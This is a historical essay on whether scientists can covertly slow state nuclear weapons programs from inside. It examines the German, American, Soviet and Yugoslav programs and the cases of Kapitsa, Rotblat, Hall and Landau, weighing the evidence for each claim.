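# Whether scientists can covertly restrain a state weapons program from inside

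## How state weapons programs depend on scientists

Covert restraint in a weapons program means deliberately slowing or weakening the program from inside while appearing to serve it. The best-known claim of such restraint concerns Nazi Germany. In *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, the historian Walker traces much of this claim to a 1946 article in which the physicist Werner Heisenberg implied that he and his colleagues had steered their uranium research away from a bomb. People have made similar claims about scientists in the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, and about prisoners who made typhus vaccine in the Buchenwald concentration camp. In the United States, people accused J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the first atomic bombs, of covert restraint.

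These cases raise three questions. The first is whether a scientist can covertly restrain a program when the state watches its experts and may punish them. The second is whether the restraint changes the outcome or the program reaches the same point by another route. The third is whether anyone can prove afterward that the restraint happened, since the person who claims it is often the only witness. The answers depend largely on what a state needs its scientists for.

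### Who decides, pays, advises and builds

Heads of government make the main decisions, with a handful of ministers and generals. On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime science organization, told President Franklin Roosevelt what British physicists had found and how much money and time a bomb might take. Roosevelt approved research but kept the decision to move to production for himself, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. A group of five then set broad policy. Bush and the chemist James Conant came from science, and the others were the vice president, the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff.

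In August 1945 Stalin set up a special committee of nine people, two of them scientists, to oversee the Soviet atomic project (historian David Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview*, 2018). He put Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the secret police, in charge. One of the two scientists, Pyotr Kapitsa, complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but could not read the score. Yugoslavia made a comparable choice in 1955, when it gave supervision of its nuclear program to Aleksandar Ranković, another secret police chief, who had once been a tailor's apprentice (Potter, Miljanic and Slaus, *Tito’s Nuclear Legacy*, 2000). In Germany, by contrast, the decisive body was Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office. Its head of research, Erich Schumann, and its nuclear specialist, Kurt Diebner, had both trained as physicists, so they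 would have been harder to mislead than Beria.

The state funds the weapons program, but sometimes very few officials know what the money is for. Roosevelt's administration hid the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program, inside the War Department's budget. Congress did not know that the cost had reached about $2 billion by the end of the war, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *The Manhattan Project*. Five years later, Truman openly asked Congress for $260 million for plants to supply atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, in *Statement by the President Regarding a Request for Supplemental Appropriations* (1950).

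Most people who work in a state weapons program are not scientists. According to official Soviet figures cited by Holloway, more than 600,000 people worked in the Soviet bomb program in 1951. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, over 100,000 prospected and mined inside the Soviet Union, and over 200,000 worked in construction. The remaining 100,000 or so worked at the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium center, and most of them ran machines or kept the sites going. Only a small group of scientists could use their knowledge to hold a program back. They have influence as advisers before the decision to build a weapon, and as heads of the technical work after it.

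The scientists who advise a government on a weapon often go on to run the work on it. Arthur Compton chaired the committee whose report Vannevar Bush sent to Roosevelt in November 1941, and then ran the American work on chain reactions. Ernest Lawrence signed that report and then took charge of one of the methods for making bomb material. Scientists also tend to be the ones who bring the idea to the state. In 1939 two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, wrote to the German army about the possibility of nuclear explosives, and the physicist Abram Ioffe drafted the directive with which Stalin began the Soviet project. An adviser who may get a laboratory out of a favorable answer has a reason to give one. Any account of scientists quietly discouraging their governments has to be weighed against this common incentive to encourage them.

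### Fission, bomb materials and critical mass

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron (an uncharged particle from inside a nucleus) strikes the right kind of nucleus, the nucleus splits and releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If this process sustains itself, it is called a chain reaction.

Natural uranium is a poor material for a bomb. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists working in England, explained that only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the light form that a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. The two forms behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant must separate them by their tiny difference in weight, for example by pushing a uranium gas through extremely fine barriers thousands of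 times. This process, called enrichment, takes very large factories.

Plutonium, the other bomb material, is made in a reactor, where a chain reaction in uranium runs at a steady rate instead of exploding. Early designs used natural uranium and a moderator, a substance such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons. While the reactor runs, some of its uranium-238 turns into plutonium, which chemists can extract from the used fuel. The reactor also produces heat, so it can supply power. This double use matters for judging motives, because a physicist who spent the war working on a reactor can say afterward that he was working on a source of energy, and he will be partly right. Walker describes the German project's "uranium machine" as a prototype for both purposes.

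Critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. A smaller piece is stable. The simplest kind of bomb uses ordinary explosive to shoot two such pieces together, as in a gun. In the plutonium bomb of 1945, explosives around the plutonium squeezed it until a runaway chain reaction began, a method called implosion.

The decision to start a bomb program depended mainly on how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. If it needed tons, no country could make one in time for the war. Frisch and Peierls put the critical size at about one pound. The MAUD Committee (1941), the group of British physicists who examined their argument, envisaged a bomb with some 25 pounds of material. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, arrived at 10 kilograms in a paper that went unpublished because of the German invasion. Compton's committee at the National Academy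 of Sciences (1941) gave only a range of 2 to 100 kilograms. A general needed a physicist to check such a calculation, and the MAUD Committee warned that its line of work would occur to any capable physicist.

A hydrogen bomb adds a further stage, in which a fission bomb heats and compresses deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fuse and release more energy. The General Advisory Committee (1949), the panel of scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought that only the difficulty of delivering such a weapon would limit its size.

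### Why officials had to take the experts' word

Leaders had to commit money to nuclear weapons on the strength of scientists' estimates, because they could not ask for the small demonstration that would normally settle doubts about a new weapon. The MAUD Committee told its government that nothing below the critical mass explodes and that even the smallest bomb would take great expense and time. The General Advisory Committee similarly warned that only a full test could settle whether a hydrogen bomb design worked. The scientists were frank about how weak their estimates were, and Compton's committee called its cost figures "only the roughest estimates". A year later Bush itemized half a billion dollars in the report on which Roosevelt based his final approval, but the final cost exceeded $2 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*.

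| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| MAUD Committee, 1941: material for a first bomb by the end of 1943 | Britain folded its effort into the American one, which tested a bomb in July 1945 |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941: bombs in three or four years with all possible effort; roughly $80–130 million | Test after three years and eight months; about $2 billion |
| Bush, December 1942 (Department of Energy): bombs possible in the first half of 1945, unlikely sooner | Test in July 1945 |
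| Igor Kurchatov, scientific head of the Soviet project (Atomic Heritage Foundation): a bomb in 1947 | Test in August 1949 |
| General Advisory Committee, October 1949: better than even chance of a hydrogen bomb within five years; no cost estimate possible | Test in November 1952 |

The American dates held up much better than the costs, partly because Compton's committee had priced only the separation of uranium-235, and the government went on to pay for several separation methods and for plutonium as well. Kurchatov missed his forecast date by two years, although he worked under Beria and had every reason to be on time. Holloway's explanation is that he had been too optimistic. Problems closed the first plutonium production reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants delivered no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The dates alone would not have shown whether the delay was deliberate.

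Forecasts became more reliable once there was hardware to examine. In 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* reported that scientific difficulties had ended Groves's hopes of having an implosion bomb by late spring. But its new dates, early July for an implosion test and around 1 August for a gun-type bomb, were nearly right. An expert who wanted to talk a government out of building a bomb would have found it much easier in 1941 than in 1945.

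Officials had some ways to check scientists' claims. In November 1942 General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, sent a chemical engineer and three men from the DuPont company to review the laboratories. They doubted that Lawrence's electromagnetic method could produce enough uranium-235 to matter, despite his impassioned case for it. Conant disagreed with them, and the two sides settled on a plant of intermediate size. This check by rival experts worked because the United States had enough experts available to carry it out.

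Beria had much less information to judge by, apart from what his spies brought him. At the plutonium plant he asked Anatoly Alexandrov, a physicist, how he could know that the metal was plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel that it was warm, and Beria replied that someone could have heated it. After the first Soviet test he asked a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946 whether this explosion had looked the same. Holloway takes these stories as signs of deep distrust, which they are. They also show that Beria could not tell by himself whether his scientists were doing their job, even though he had the power to have them shot.

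### The programs in outline

German work began in April 1939, a few months after the discovery of fission, and by the autumn Army Ordnance had divided it among several institutes. By the end of 1941 the scientists had established that a reactor was feasible, which in Walker's judgment put them almost level with the British and Americans. A 150-page report, probably by Diebner and younger colleagues, then urged Army Ordnance to move to industrial scale. Army Ordnance refused because the war had turned against Germany, essential materials were scarce and a bomb was a distant prospect, and no one reopened the question. Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's later book in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, attributes the failure to several causes, including poor coordination, low priority and limited resources. The project ended in 1945, when an American intelligence unit, the Alsos Mission, seized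 its papers and arrested its leading scientists. It had produced neither a bomb nor a self-sustaining reactor.

Fear of the German project was a major reason for the American one. Walker writes in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) that it is hard to imagine the United States investing on such a scale without credible reports of German work. Roosevelt approved full-sized plants for both uranium and plutonium on 28 December 1942. The Manhattan Project met its goal in the summer of 1945 with the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The government ended the project in December 1946, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over its work.

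The Soviet bomb project began with a directive that Stalin signed on 28 September 1942, and it stayed small for three years. Holloway estimates that in early 1945 it employed about as many people as the German project, perhaps 1,000 or fewer. Hiroshima led Stalin to make the bomb the state's first priority within two weeks, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. The project successfully tested its first bomb, a plutonium device that followed the American design, in August 1949.

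That test reopened an argument in Washington over the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out effort to develop it, advice that later counted against him at a security hearing. The Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) records that three months later President Harry Truman directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Truman needed scientists to tell him whether the weapon was possible, but he was free to ignore their advice on whether to build it. The program succeeded in November 1952 with a test in the Pacific equal to about ten million tons of TNT.

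Yugoslavia had two nuclear weapons programs. According to Stevan Dedijer, a former director of its main nuclear institute at Vinča, Josip Broz Tito's government decided in the late 1940s to acquire the ability to build a bomb. Three research institutes opened between 1948 and 1950, near Belgrade and in Ljubljana and Zagreb, and by 1953 the state had spent about $35 million on them. Tito shelved the weapons work in the early 1960s. Potter and his co-authors, two of them physicists with experience of the later program, call his reasons a puzzle and suggest several, including the cost, slow progress and a weaker Soviet threat. India's nuclear test in May 1974 prompted Yugoslavia to resume weapons work, using civilian nuclear power as cover. The second program ended in July 1987, when officials told its scientists that the Yugoslav presidency had decided to stop it. Little has become public since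 about why.

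## What covert restraint is and what it is not

A late result, like Kurchatov's, is poor evidence of covert restraint by itself. The term applies only when five conditions all hold, and a case that fails any of them is something more ordinary.

| Condition | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|
| The scientist works inside the program | Exit, or an outsider's refusal to help |
| The scientist could have done more | An honest attempt that fell short |
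| The scientist intends to hold the program back | Boredom, fear, fatigue or honest error |
| The scientist hides this from the state | Open refusal or protest |
| The program gets its result later, or gets a weaker one, because of the scientist | A failed attempt at restraint |

It is hard to show that a scientist could have done more, because nobody knows in advance how long an unsolved problem should take. Intention is also hard to show. Withheld effort, which means doing only the assigned tasks, may come from a wish to deny the state a weapon, but it may also come from resentment or a wish to get back to one's own research. Anyone who reads Lev Landau's minimum effort in the Soviet bomb project as restraint has to rule out those other motives.

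Covert restraint, as defined here, requires a result because the famous claims are about results. Some people would drop this requirement, since a scientist who tries to slow a program and fails has shown the same courage as one who succeeds. Those who accept what Heisenberg implied in 1946 give him some credit for Germany not having a bomb. To earn that credit, he must have caused a counterfactual delay, which is how much later a program finished than it would have without the restraint. The delay may be zero if a second team was doing the same work at full speed.

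A scientist who meets all five conditions can use several methods besides withholding effort. One is slanted advice, which means telling decision-makers things, true or false, chosen to make them give up or wait. Another is hidden sabotage, which means presenting work as sound while knowing it is faulty. A director can also steer people and money toward other research.

### Kapitsa's letters to Stalin

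Pyotr Kapitsa asked to leave the Soviet bomb project in letters to Stalin, so he did not act covertly. He was a low-temperature physicist who had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years when he visited home in 1934 and Soviet officials refused to let him go back. He learned to deal with the leadership by letter, and Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, counts 45 letters to Stalin alone, many of them blunt. In some he pleaded for arrested colleagues, and Landau was released from prison in 1939 after two such letters.

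By 1945 Kapitsa ran a government department for industrial oxygen and sat on the special committee for the bomb. On 3 October he wrote to Stalin that Beria should learn more respect for scientists, and he asked to be released from all his administrative duties. Stalin did not answer. Kapitsa's letter of 25 November, which contains the remark about the conductor's baton, dealt only with the bomb. He wanted a two-year plan for building the plants, a single approach under one leader, a rule that administrators' orders needed a scientist's signature, and quicker and cheaper ways to make the weapon. He complained that he felt responsible for the whole project but had "no power to do things my way", and he again asked to leave. Stalin released him from the bomb work in December.

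Outwardly, this was open refusal, since the state could see that Kapitsa declined the work. But his letters suggest that he did not mean to hold the bomb back. Kozhevnikov suggests that the requests for release may have been rhetoric, and that Kapitsa's real message was that he could do the job better with more power. Kapitsa also disagreed with how Kurchatov ran the work. Kurchatov pursued several types of reactor and every method of separation at once, and the project's leaders gave similar tasks to two groups to compare their results. Kapitsa thought this redundancy wasted scarce materials and specialists. Someone who wanted to slow the project might also have argued against duplicate teams, since they were one of the few checks the state had on its scientists, but nothing suggests that Kapitsa had this in mind.

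Kapitsa was punished for the quarrel, though the official charges concerned oxygen. In the spring of 1946 a state commission reviewed his newest oxygen machine and found only slight defects. The government then widened the inquiry to all his department's work and added new members to the commission, including three engineers he regarded as scientific opponents. A month later the enlarged commission reported that German machines were much more economical than his. He lost the oxygen department and, in August, the directorship of his own institute. He withdrew to his country house and continued small experiments there. He also lost one university chair in 1947 and another in January 1950, the second probably because he had stayed away from the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday. Kozhevnikov has found no document proving that Beria arranged the dismissals, but thinks it likely on circumstantial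 evidence. Kapitsa wrote to the new leadership soon after Beria's arrest in 1953, and he got his institute back in 1955.

Some later writers have held that Kapitsa refused on moral grounds to build the bomb. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union after Stalin, remembered a less noble reason in a passage in Time's *Special Section*. When he asked Kapitsa to work on defense, Kapitsa replied that military research was secret and that he wanted to be famous. Khrushchev was annoyed and refused to let him travel abroad, for which he later apologized. This is one man's memory of a conversation that took place years after the letters to Stalin, and Khrushchev had a motive to justify refusing the travel.

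Kapitsa's conduct is better evidence than either story. During the war he had supplied oxygen to the air force and to the makers of explosives. After his fall, he wrote letters in 1948 and 1950 trying to interest Stalin and Malenkov in the military significance of his new research. A moral objection would have been dangerous to put in a letter to Stalin, so its absence from the 1945 letters proves little. But a man with a settled objection to weapons work is unlikely to have offered to do more of it. The professional motive, strengthened by personal dislike of Beria, best fits his conduct in 1945.

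### Rotblat's exit and Hall's leak

When Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, he kept a secret from his colleagues, but the authorities knew it. Rotblat was a Polish physicist who had started bomb research in Liverpool in 1939 because he feared a German bomb. *Rotblat Account* describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked Rotblat, but he later told a contributor to The New York Review of Books that it was not what finally made him leave. He left because James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him that Germany was not working on a bomb. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

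When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there produced a thick file and accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that agents had invented conversations in the file. The chief conceded that it was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, so Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. According to the Nuclear Museum, the accusation still kept him out of the United States until 1964.

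Rotblat's departure was exit, which means leaving the program, whether or not one gives the reason. He is not a candidate for covert restraint, since he did not claim to have worked slowly or to have wanted the project to fail. He asked others who had shared his fear of Germany why they stayed. The reason they gave most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped that it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He does not list a wish to slow the work from inside, but a colleague with that wish would have had good reason to hide it.

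Accounts of Rotblat's exit differ in their details. In 1985 he recalled Groves's phrase as "the real purpose", but in Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, from 1989, he recalled Groves calling it only one purpose of the project. He also insisted in the interview that Chadwick's news reached him in October 1944, while the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* gives November. These differences don't put his exit in doubt, because he left the laboratory on a known date and officials knew why. With covert restraint there is usually no such outward event, only a retrospective claim, meaning a later statement about what one intended at the time.

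Theodore Hall, by contrast, stayed at Los Alamos and deceived the state. He arrived in January 1944 at 18, carried out experiments for the implosion bomb and helped determine the critical mass for the uranium bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Theodore Hall*. That October, on leave in New York, he contacted Soviet intelligence and handed over a report on how implosion worked. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but the government never charged him. In a statement published in 1997 in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*, he wrote that he had feared an American monopoly of atomic weapons if a depression followed the war, but he admitted no specific act of espionage.

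Hall worked inside the program and hid what he was doing, but there is no sign that he held the American work back. A maker of a film about him told SpyCast (2023) that he was promoted because he performed so well. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, writes that the Los Alamos spies did more or less their normal jobs, but for two masters. He adds that the physicist Hans Bethe stressed how hard Klaus Fuchs, the best known of them, had worked for the Americans, the British and the Russians.

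Hall wanted to end a monopoly, and he pursued this by helping a second program. The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* cites an estimate by his biographers, Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, that he and Fuchs brought the Soviet bomb forward by two to five years. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is very hard to quantify because the Soviets redid all the work themselves. He is also wary of Hall's stated motive, because concern for the balance of power was easier to profess in 1997 than in 1944.

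According to Wellerstein, Groves's security service caught none of the spies at Los Alamos. The same service followed Rotblat for months. An insider could evidently hide his loyalties even in a closely watched laboratory. But the spies Hall and Fuchs did good official work, which helped to protect them. A scientist who covertly holds back lacks that protection because he has to let his work suffer and then account for it.

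### Exit, voice, loyalty and neglect

The usual terms for how unhappy members of an organization respond come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). Exit is quitting, and voice is pressing for change from within. In Hirschman's account, loyalty makes members put off leaving and gives their complaints more force, because they could still go. Rotblat's case is exit. Kapitsa used voice and backed it with an offer to leave, but the tactic failed when Stalin accepted the offer. Hirschman's scheme has no obvious place for someone who stays, says nothing and does less than he could.

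Psychologists later added neglect to Hirschman's exit, voice and loyalty. Rusbult and Zembrodt (1983) studied how people respond to dissatisfaction in romantic relationships and found all four responses. Loyalty meant passively waiting for things to improve, and neglect meant passively letting the relationship deteriorate. Hirschman had dealt with neglect only as pathological behavior, according to an encyclopedia article that shares his book's title, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Researchers soon applied the four responses to jobs. Rusbult and Lowery, in *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues*, tested them on a 1979 survey of American federal employees and found that employees who were satisfied or had more invested in their jobs tended toward voice and loyalty and away from exit and neglect.

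Neglect is the closest match for covert restraint, and withheld effort would look the same to a manager. But a clerk who neglects his job because he has stopped caring doesn't want his ministry to fail, and he may not bother to hide his neglect. Covert restraint can also be active, through slanted advice or hidden sabotage. The survey result is of limited use here too, because it concerns people who dislike their jobs. A physicist may enjoy the work, the colleagues and the apartment that comes with the job, and object only to what the program will produce.

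The scheme does help explain where to expect covert restraint. Under Stalin, a scientist could not count on being allowed to leave, and complaint was dangerous for anyone with less standing than Kapitsa. With little chance of exit or voice, a dissatisfied scientist could only wait or quietly do less.

### Three borderline cases

Suppose a physicist works on a bomb and hopes it will prove impossible, but does every calculation as well as she can. Bethe later worked on the hydrogen bomb with a similar hope. The physicist is inside the program and may well hide her hope from the state. But she neither holds back any work nor intends to, so her hope does not hinder the program. Most writers would agree that this is not covert restraint.

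They might disagree about whether anyone can keep such a hope from affecting their work. Research involves many small choices, such as whether to recheck a discouraging result or spend another week on a method that looks unpromising, and a hope can influence these choices without any decision to hold back. A suspicious official would want to know whether a scientist checked encouraging results as carefully as discouraging ones. If she did not, she could have done more and may have delayed the program, but the cause would still be bias because she never intended the delay.

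Suppose that a physicist gives his government an honest estimate that a bomb would take ten years. The government drops the idea, and he is secretly delighted. He works inside the program and his advice has stopped the work, but he also did what his employers asked as well as he could, so it is doubtful that he held anything back. The main dispute is over whether he meant to stop the work or was just glad that it stopped. One way to settle it is to ask what he would have said if his calculation had come out at two years. If he would still have said ten, he was prepared to deceive, and his advice was true only by luck. Otherwise, he gave honest advice that happened to please him.

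The case changes if the adviser could choose which true things to tell. Compton's committee estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms. An adviser who told a minister only that a bomb might need 100 kilograms would have said nothing false, but he would have left out the low end of the estimate, which made the project worth starting. If he did so to discourage the minister, his slanted advice would meet the conditions of intention and concealment as fully as a lie would. Defining deception as false statement would excuse him, which seems too lenient, because the minister relied on him for the whole estimate and had no way to notice the omission.

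The hardest case is a physicist who never looks for the solution to a problem because he does not want to find it. He works inside the program and does what he is assigned. He could have looked, so in one sense he could have done more, but nobody, including him, knows whether he could have succeeded, because he never tried. His intention is also unclear. He may have decided to leave the problem alone, or he may have found other tasks more pressing for three years and understood why only afterward. A writer who requires a conscious plan would count only the first possibility as covert restraint. Another might count both, reasoning that avoiding a question for a reason is a way of acting on that reason.

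The stricter view is safer for judging historical claims. Almost any scientist whose program failed can say later that he had not really wanted to find the answer, and he may come to believe it. The stricter view requires some evidence from the time that he decided to avoid it, such as a remark to a friend or a promising line of work that he dropped without a technical reason. Even with such evidence, the effect of his avoidance depends on other people, because if a colleague solves the problem a month later, the
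program has been delayed by a month at most.

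## Landau's minimum effort in the Soviet bomb project

Lev Landau headed the theoretical division of the Institute for Physical Problems in Moscow, which Kapitsa had founded. His group did calculations for the first Soviet atomic bomb and then for the first hydrogen bomb. People who claim to have restrained a weapons program can seldom point to remarks they made to friends at the time. Several of Landau's survive because some of the people he confided in were informing on him.

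The remarks come from a report that the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent to the Communist Party's Central Committee in December 1957. An English translation appears in the Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism*. Vladimir Kirillin, a physicist who headed the committee's department for research and higher education, had asked for the report. The covering note gives no reason, but several pages of the report concern Landau's wish to travel abroad and the chance that he would not return. The information came from informers around Landau and from listening devices.

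### Landau's private remarks

In their summary, the compilers write that Landau had very important work to do for the nuclear weapons ministry and that in 1952 he was determined to do as little as possible. In the passage they quote, Landau says that a reasonable person should keep as far as he can from practical work of this kind and use all his strength to stay out of the heart of nuclear affairs, but should refuse or withdraw "very carefully". He is talking about keeping away from the work, which is different from doing it badly.

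In January 1953 Landau told a close friend, also a scientist, that without "Clause 5" he would do only pure science, in which he was falling behind. Clause 5 was the entry for ethnicity in Soviet identity papers, and Landau was Jewish. He said the secret work gave him "some influence". He did not care whether Soviet physics ranked first or tenth in the world, and he called himself "an educated slave".

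Two years later Landau followed his own advice about careful refusal. In late March 1955 Avraami Zavenyagin, the minister responsible for nuclear weapons, called in Landau and the physicist Vitaly Ginzburg to discuss secret projects. On the way, Landau warned Ginzburg not to ask for him to be assigned to the work. Zavenyagin was friendly, and Landau quickly convinced the others that he should not take part. He felt unable to refuse an offer to discuss these matters occasionally, but he told an informer afterward that no such talks would take place.

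This was an open refusal that included one insincere promise. It was also much safer than it would have been in 1952, since Stalin had died and Beria had fallen. Physics Today's *From the Atomic Bomb to the Landau Institute* describes Isaak Khalatnikov as one of Landau's first students and later his senior associate. A chapter title in Khalatnikov's memoir begins "He Is Gone, I Am Not Afraid of Him Anymore" and goes on to a refusal to work on "this" again. The chapter appears among those about Landau, which suggests that the words are Landau's. If they are, fear had kept him at the work until Stalin died.

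Near its beginning, the KGB report describes Landau more favorably, saying that experts thought him capable of new discoveries but that his work consisted mainly of specific tasks, which he performed "in good faith". This is consistent with both the passage about 1952 and withheld effort. A theorist can calculate well without ever proposing a better design or volunteering for the next problem. His employer can check his calculations but can't tell what ideas he might have had. Withholding effort is therefore safer than handing in faulty work, which Landau had particular reason to avoid because the authorities had arrested his father for sabotage in 1930. But withholding effort has a limited effect, because the state still gets any work it knows to request.

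### The reliability of the KGB report

Landau did not know that anyone would keep these remarks, so he was not trying to shape his reputation among historians, which is an advantage over a claim made after a war. The report also includes material in his favor, such as approving comments on Soviet policy after October 1953, which its compilers could have left out if they had only wanted to ruin him.

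The evidence about weapons, however, is weaker than the evidence about his politics. The conversations that the listening devices clearly caught date from 1956 and 1957 and are about Hungary, Lenin and foreign travel. The compilers appear to have relied on informers for the remarks of 1952, 1953 and 1955. These informers wrote from memory and may have made his remarks sound stronger than they were. But several of them reported similar arguments, so outright invention is unlikely.

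The compilers make at least one factual error. They date Landau's arrest to 1939, but *The Life and Legacy of Pomeranchuk*, an account of a physicist who had followed Landau to Moscow, dates it to 1938 and says that Landau spent a year in prison. The KGB's predecessor made the arrest, so the error is odd unless it was introduced during copying or translation.

The site's editor notes that nobody has verified the translation, that the scanned original is hard to read, and that he rewrote the English in places. The Bukovsky Archive (2016) published an excerpt with a second translation of the passage on Hungary, which has the same meaning in different words. The Hungarians are a "warrior-nation" in one version and a "heroic nation" in the other. The uncertain wording hardly affects the evidence that Landau admired the Hungarian rebels, but it matters more for a phrase like "some influence".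 Landau may well have meant that secret work protected him as a Jew, as the reference to Clause 5 suggests, but the English does not make this explicit.

People can also misrepresent themselves in private. In December 1956 Landau called himself a free-thinking man and other scientists "miserable lackeys". Someone who saw himself this way would have wanted his friends to believe that he did as little for the state as he could. The report is therefore good evidence that Landau disliked weapons work and wanted to get out of it, but much weaker evidence of how hard he worked.

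### The layer cake calculations

His group's results are a better guide to that. The first Soviet hydrogen bomb used Andrei Sakharov's "layer cake" design, which alternated layers of fusion fuel and fissile material. Landau's group had to calculate how it would explode. The historian Gennady Gorelik describes this work in *The World of Andrei Sakharov*, in a passage reprinted in the blog post *Landau, Sakharov, and thermonuclear instabilities* (2019). Existing methods would have taken years and the project needed an answer in months, so the group needed a new method. It finished the calculation by hand, although the Americans had put off a similar problem until they had computers.

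The calculators solved the equations on a grid, replacing a continuous explosion with values at separate points and moving those values forward in small steps of time. Each step introduces small errors, and if the method is unstable, they grow until the result is useless. An error that grows by a tenth at every step is nearly 14,000 times as large after a hundred steps. Theorists at Landau's institute recognized this danger and found a method that avoided it. The project had also set up a parallel group under the mathematician Andrei Tikhonov as a safeguard, and that group denied that the problem existed. Another mathematician, Mstislav Keldysh, led a meeting of several days on the dispute. Based on Keldysh's opinion, the general in charge of weapons development ruled that Landau's institute was right, and Tikhonov's group changed its method.

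Landau's group had an excellent opportunity for covert restraint, because the official safeguard had missed the flaw. If they had kept quiet, the project might have gone ahead with meaningless numbers, and two teams would have shared the blame. Instead, the group argued the point and won. Gorelik does not say who first noticed the instability, so raising it may not have been Landau's personal choice, and a failed test would have been dangerous for everyone who had worked on the numbers. But a leader bent on weakening the bomb could have discouraged the argument. The work dates from 1951 and 1952, according to a lecture on the method that Landau published in 1958, so he was making his largest known contribution to the hydrogen bomb at about the time when, by the KGB's account, he was determined to do as little as possible.

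The kind of work Landau did fits the KGB's description better than the amount he did. Gorelik points out that Landau, a theoretical physicist, was doing computational mathematics on problems Sakharov had assigned. He supplied a method for testing someone else's design, and Gorelik gives no sign that he offered designs of his own.

Landau received the Order of Lenin and a Stalin Prize of the Second Degree for the atomic bomb, and the title of Hero of Socialist Labor and a Stalin Prize of the First Degree for the hydrogen bomb. These awards show that the government valued the results, but they are weak evidence of eagerness. A decree of March 1946 had set out which achievements would earn which rewards, so a reluctant scientist could qualify if his group succeeded. One clause, quoted by Chernyshev (2025) of the Sarov weapons laboratory, promised the leader of successful work on plutonium production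 a million rubles as well as both top honors. The archives support the view that Landau's group succeeded. Kiselev (2008), in *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project*, credits him with an important contribution to reactor theory and to the calculations for the first atomic and hydrogen bombs.

### Self-protection and its price

Most of the reasons Landau gave were personal. He wanted to do pure science, and he thought that an intelligent man who hoped to be happy should avoid tasks set by the state. The KGB added that by 1957 his wish to stay out of secret work had much to do with his wish to travel. He also had a political reason, since he thought a state based on oppression was especially worth avoiding. But he does not say in any of the remarks in the report that he wanted to keep the bomb from Stalin, or that he feared what it would do to people.

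Landau could have been killed for saying in 1952 that he was holding the weapon back, so the lack of such a remark from that year is only weak evidence that he wasn't. The lack of one from later years is stronger evidence. By 1957 he was calling Lenin the first fascist where KGB devices could pick it up, and he told the visiting American physicist Victor Weisskopf, without permission, that he had worked on the bomb calculations, though less than his colleague Igor Tamm. A claim to have held the weapon back would have interested Weisskopf, and the KGB even more, but the KGB's compilers mention none.

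Landau also had to do enough work to protect himself. Hargittai, who has written a book of portraits of Soviet scientists, says that the weapons project sheltered physicists between 1948 and 1953, when Stalin's persecution of Jews and of certain sciences was at its worst. Holloway says in his interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Beria protected Jewish scientists only as long as they were useful. When a party group attacked the physicist Lev Altshuler for defending genetics, his director told Beria that the laboratory needed him. Beria asked whether it really did, was told yes, and left Altshuler alone. Landau, who had already been imprisoned once, could not rely on this kind of protection if he let his group fail. If he wanted safety more than he wanted a weaker bomb, it made sense to do good work on a few assigned tasks.

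The security officers lived with the same fear. Gorelik describes a sheet of graph paper that showed the full geometry of the hydrogen bomb, handwritten because no typist could be trusted with it. The sheet disappeared at Tikhonov's institute, where someone may have thrown it out with some drafts. An official from the ministry came to investigate, and the institute's head of security shot himself the following Monday.

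### Colleagues who believed in the bomb

Landau's attitude was unusual. Chernyshev credits all the nuclear weapons specialists with the utmost enthusiasm, as one might expect from a member of a weapons laboratory writing for an anniversary. Hargittai says more carefully that, with few exceptions, Soviet scientists were dedicated to the program, at least at first. They had come through a war for national survival, and the state taught them that a worse enemy might follow. Fear of punishment and hope of rewards also gave them reasons to work hard, so hard work alone does not show what a scientist believed.

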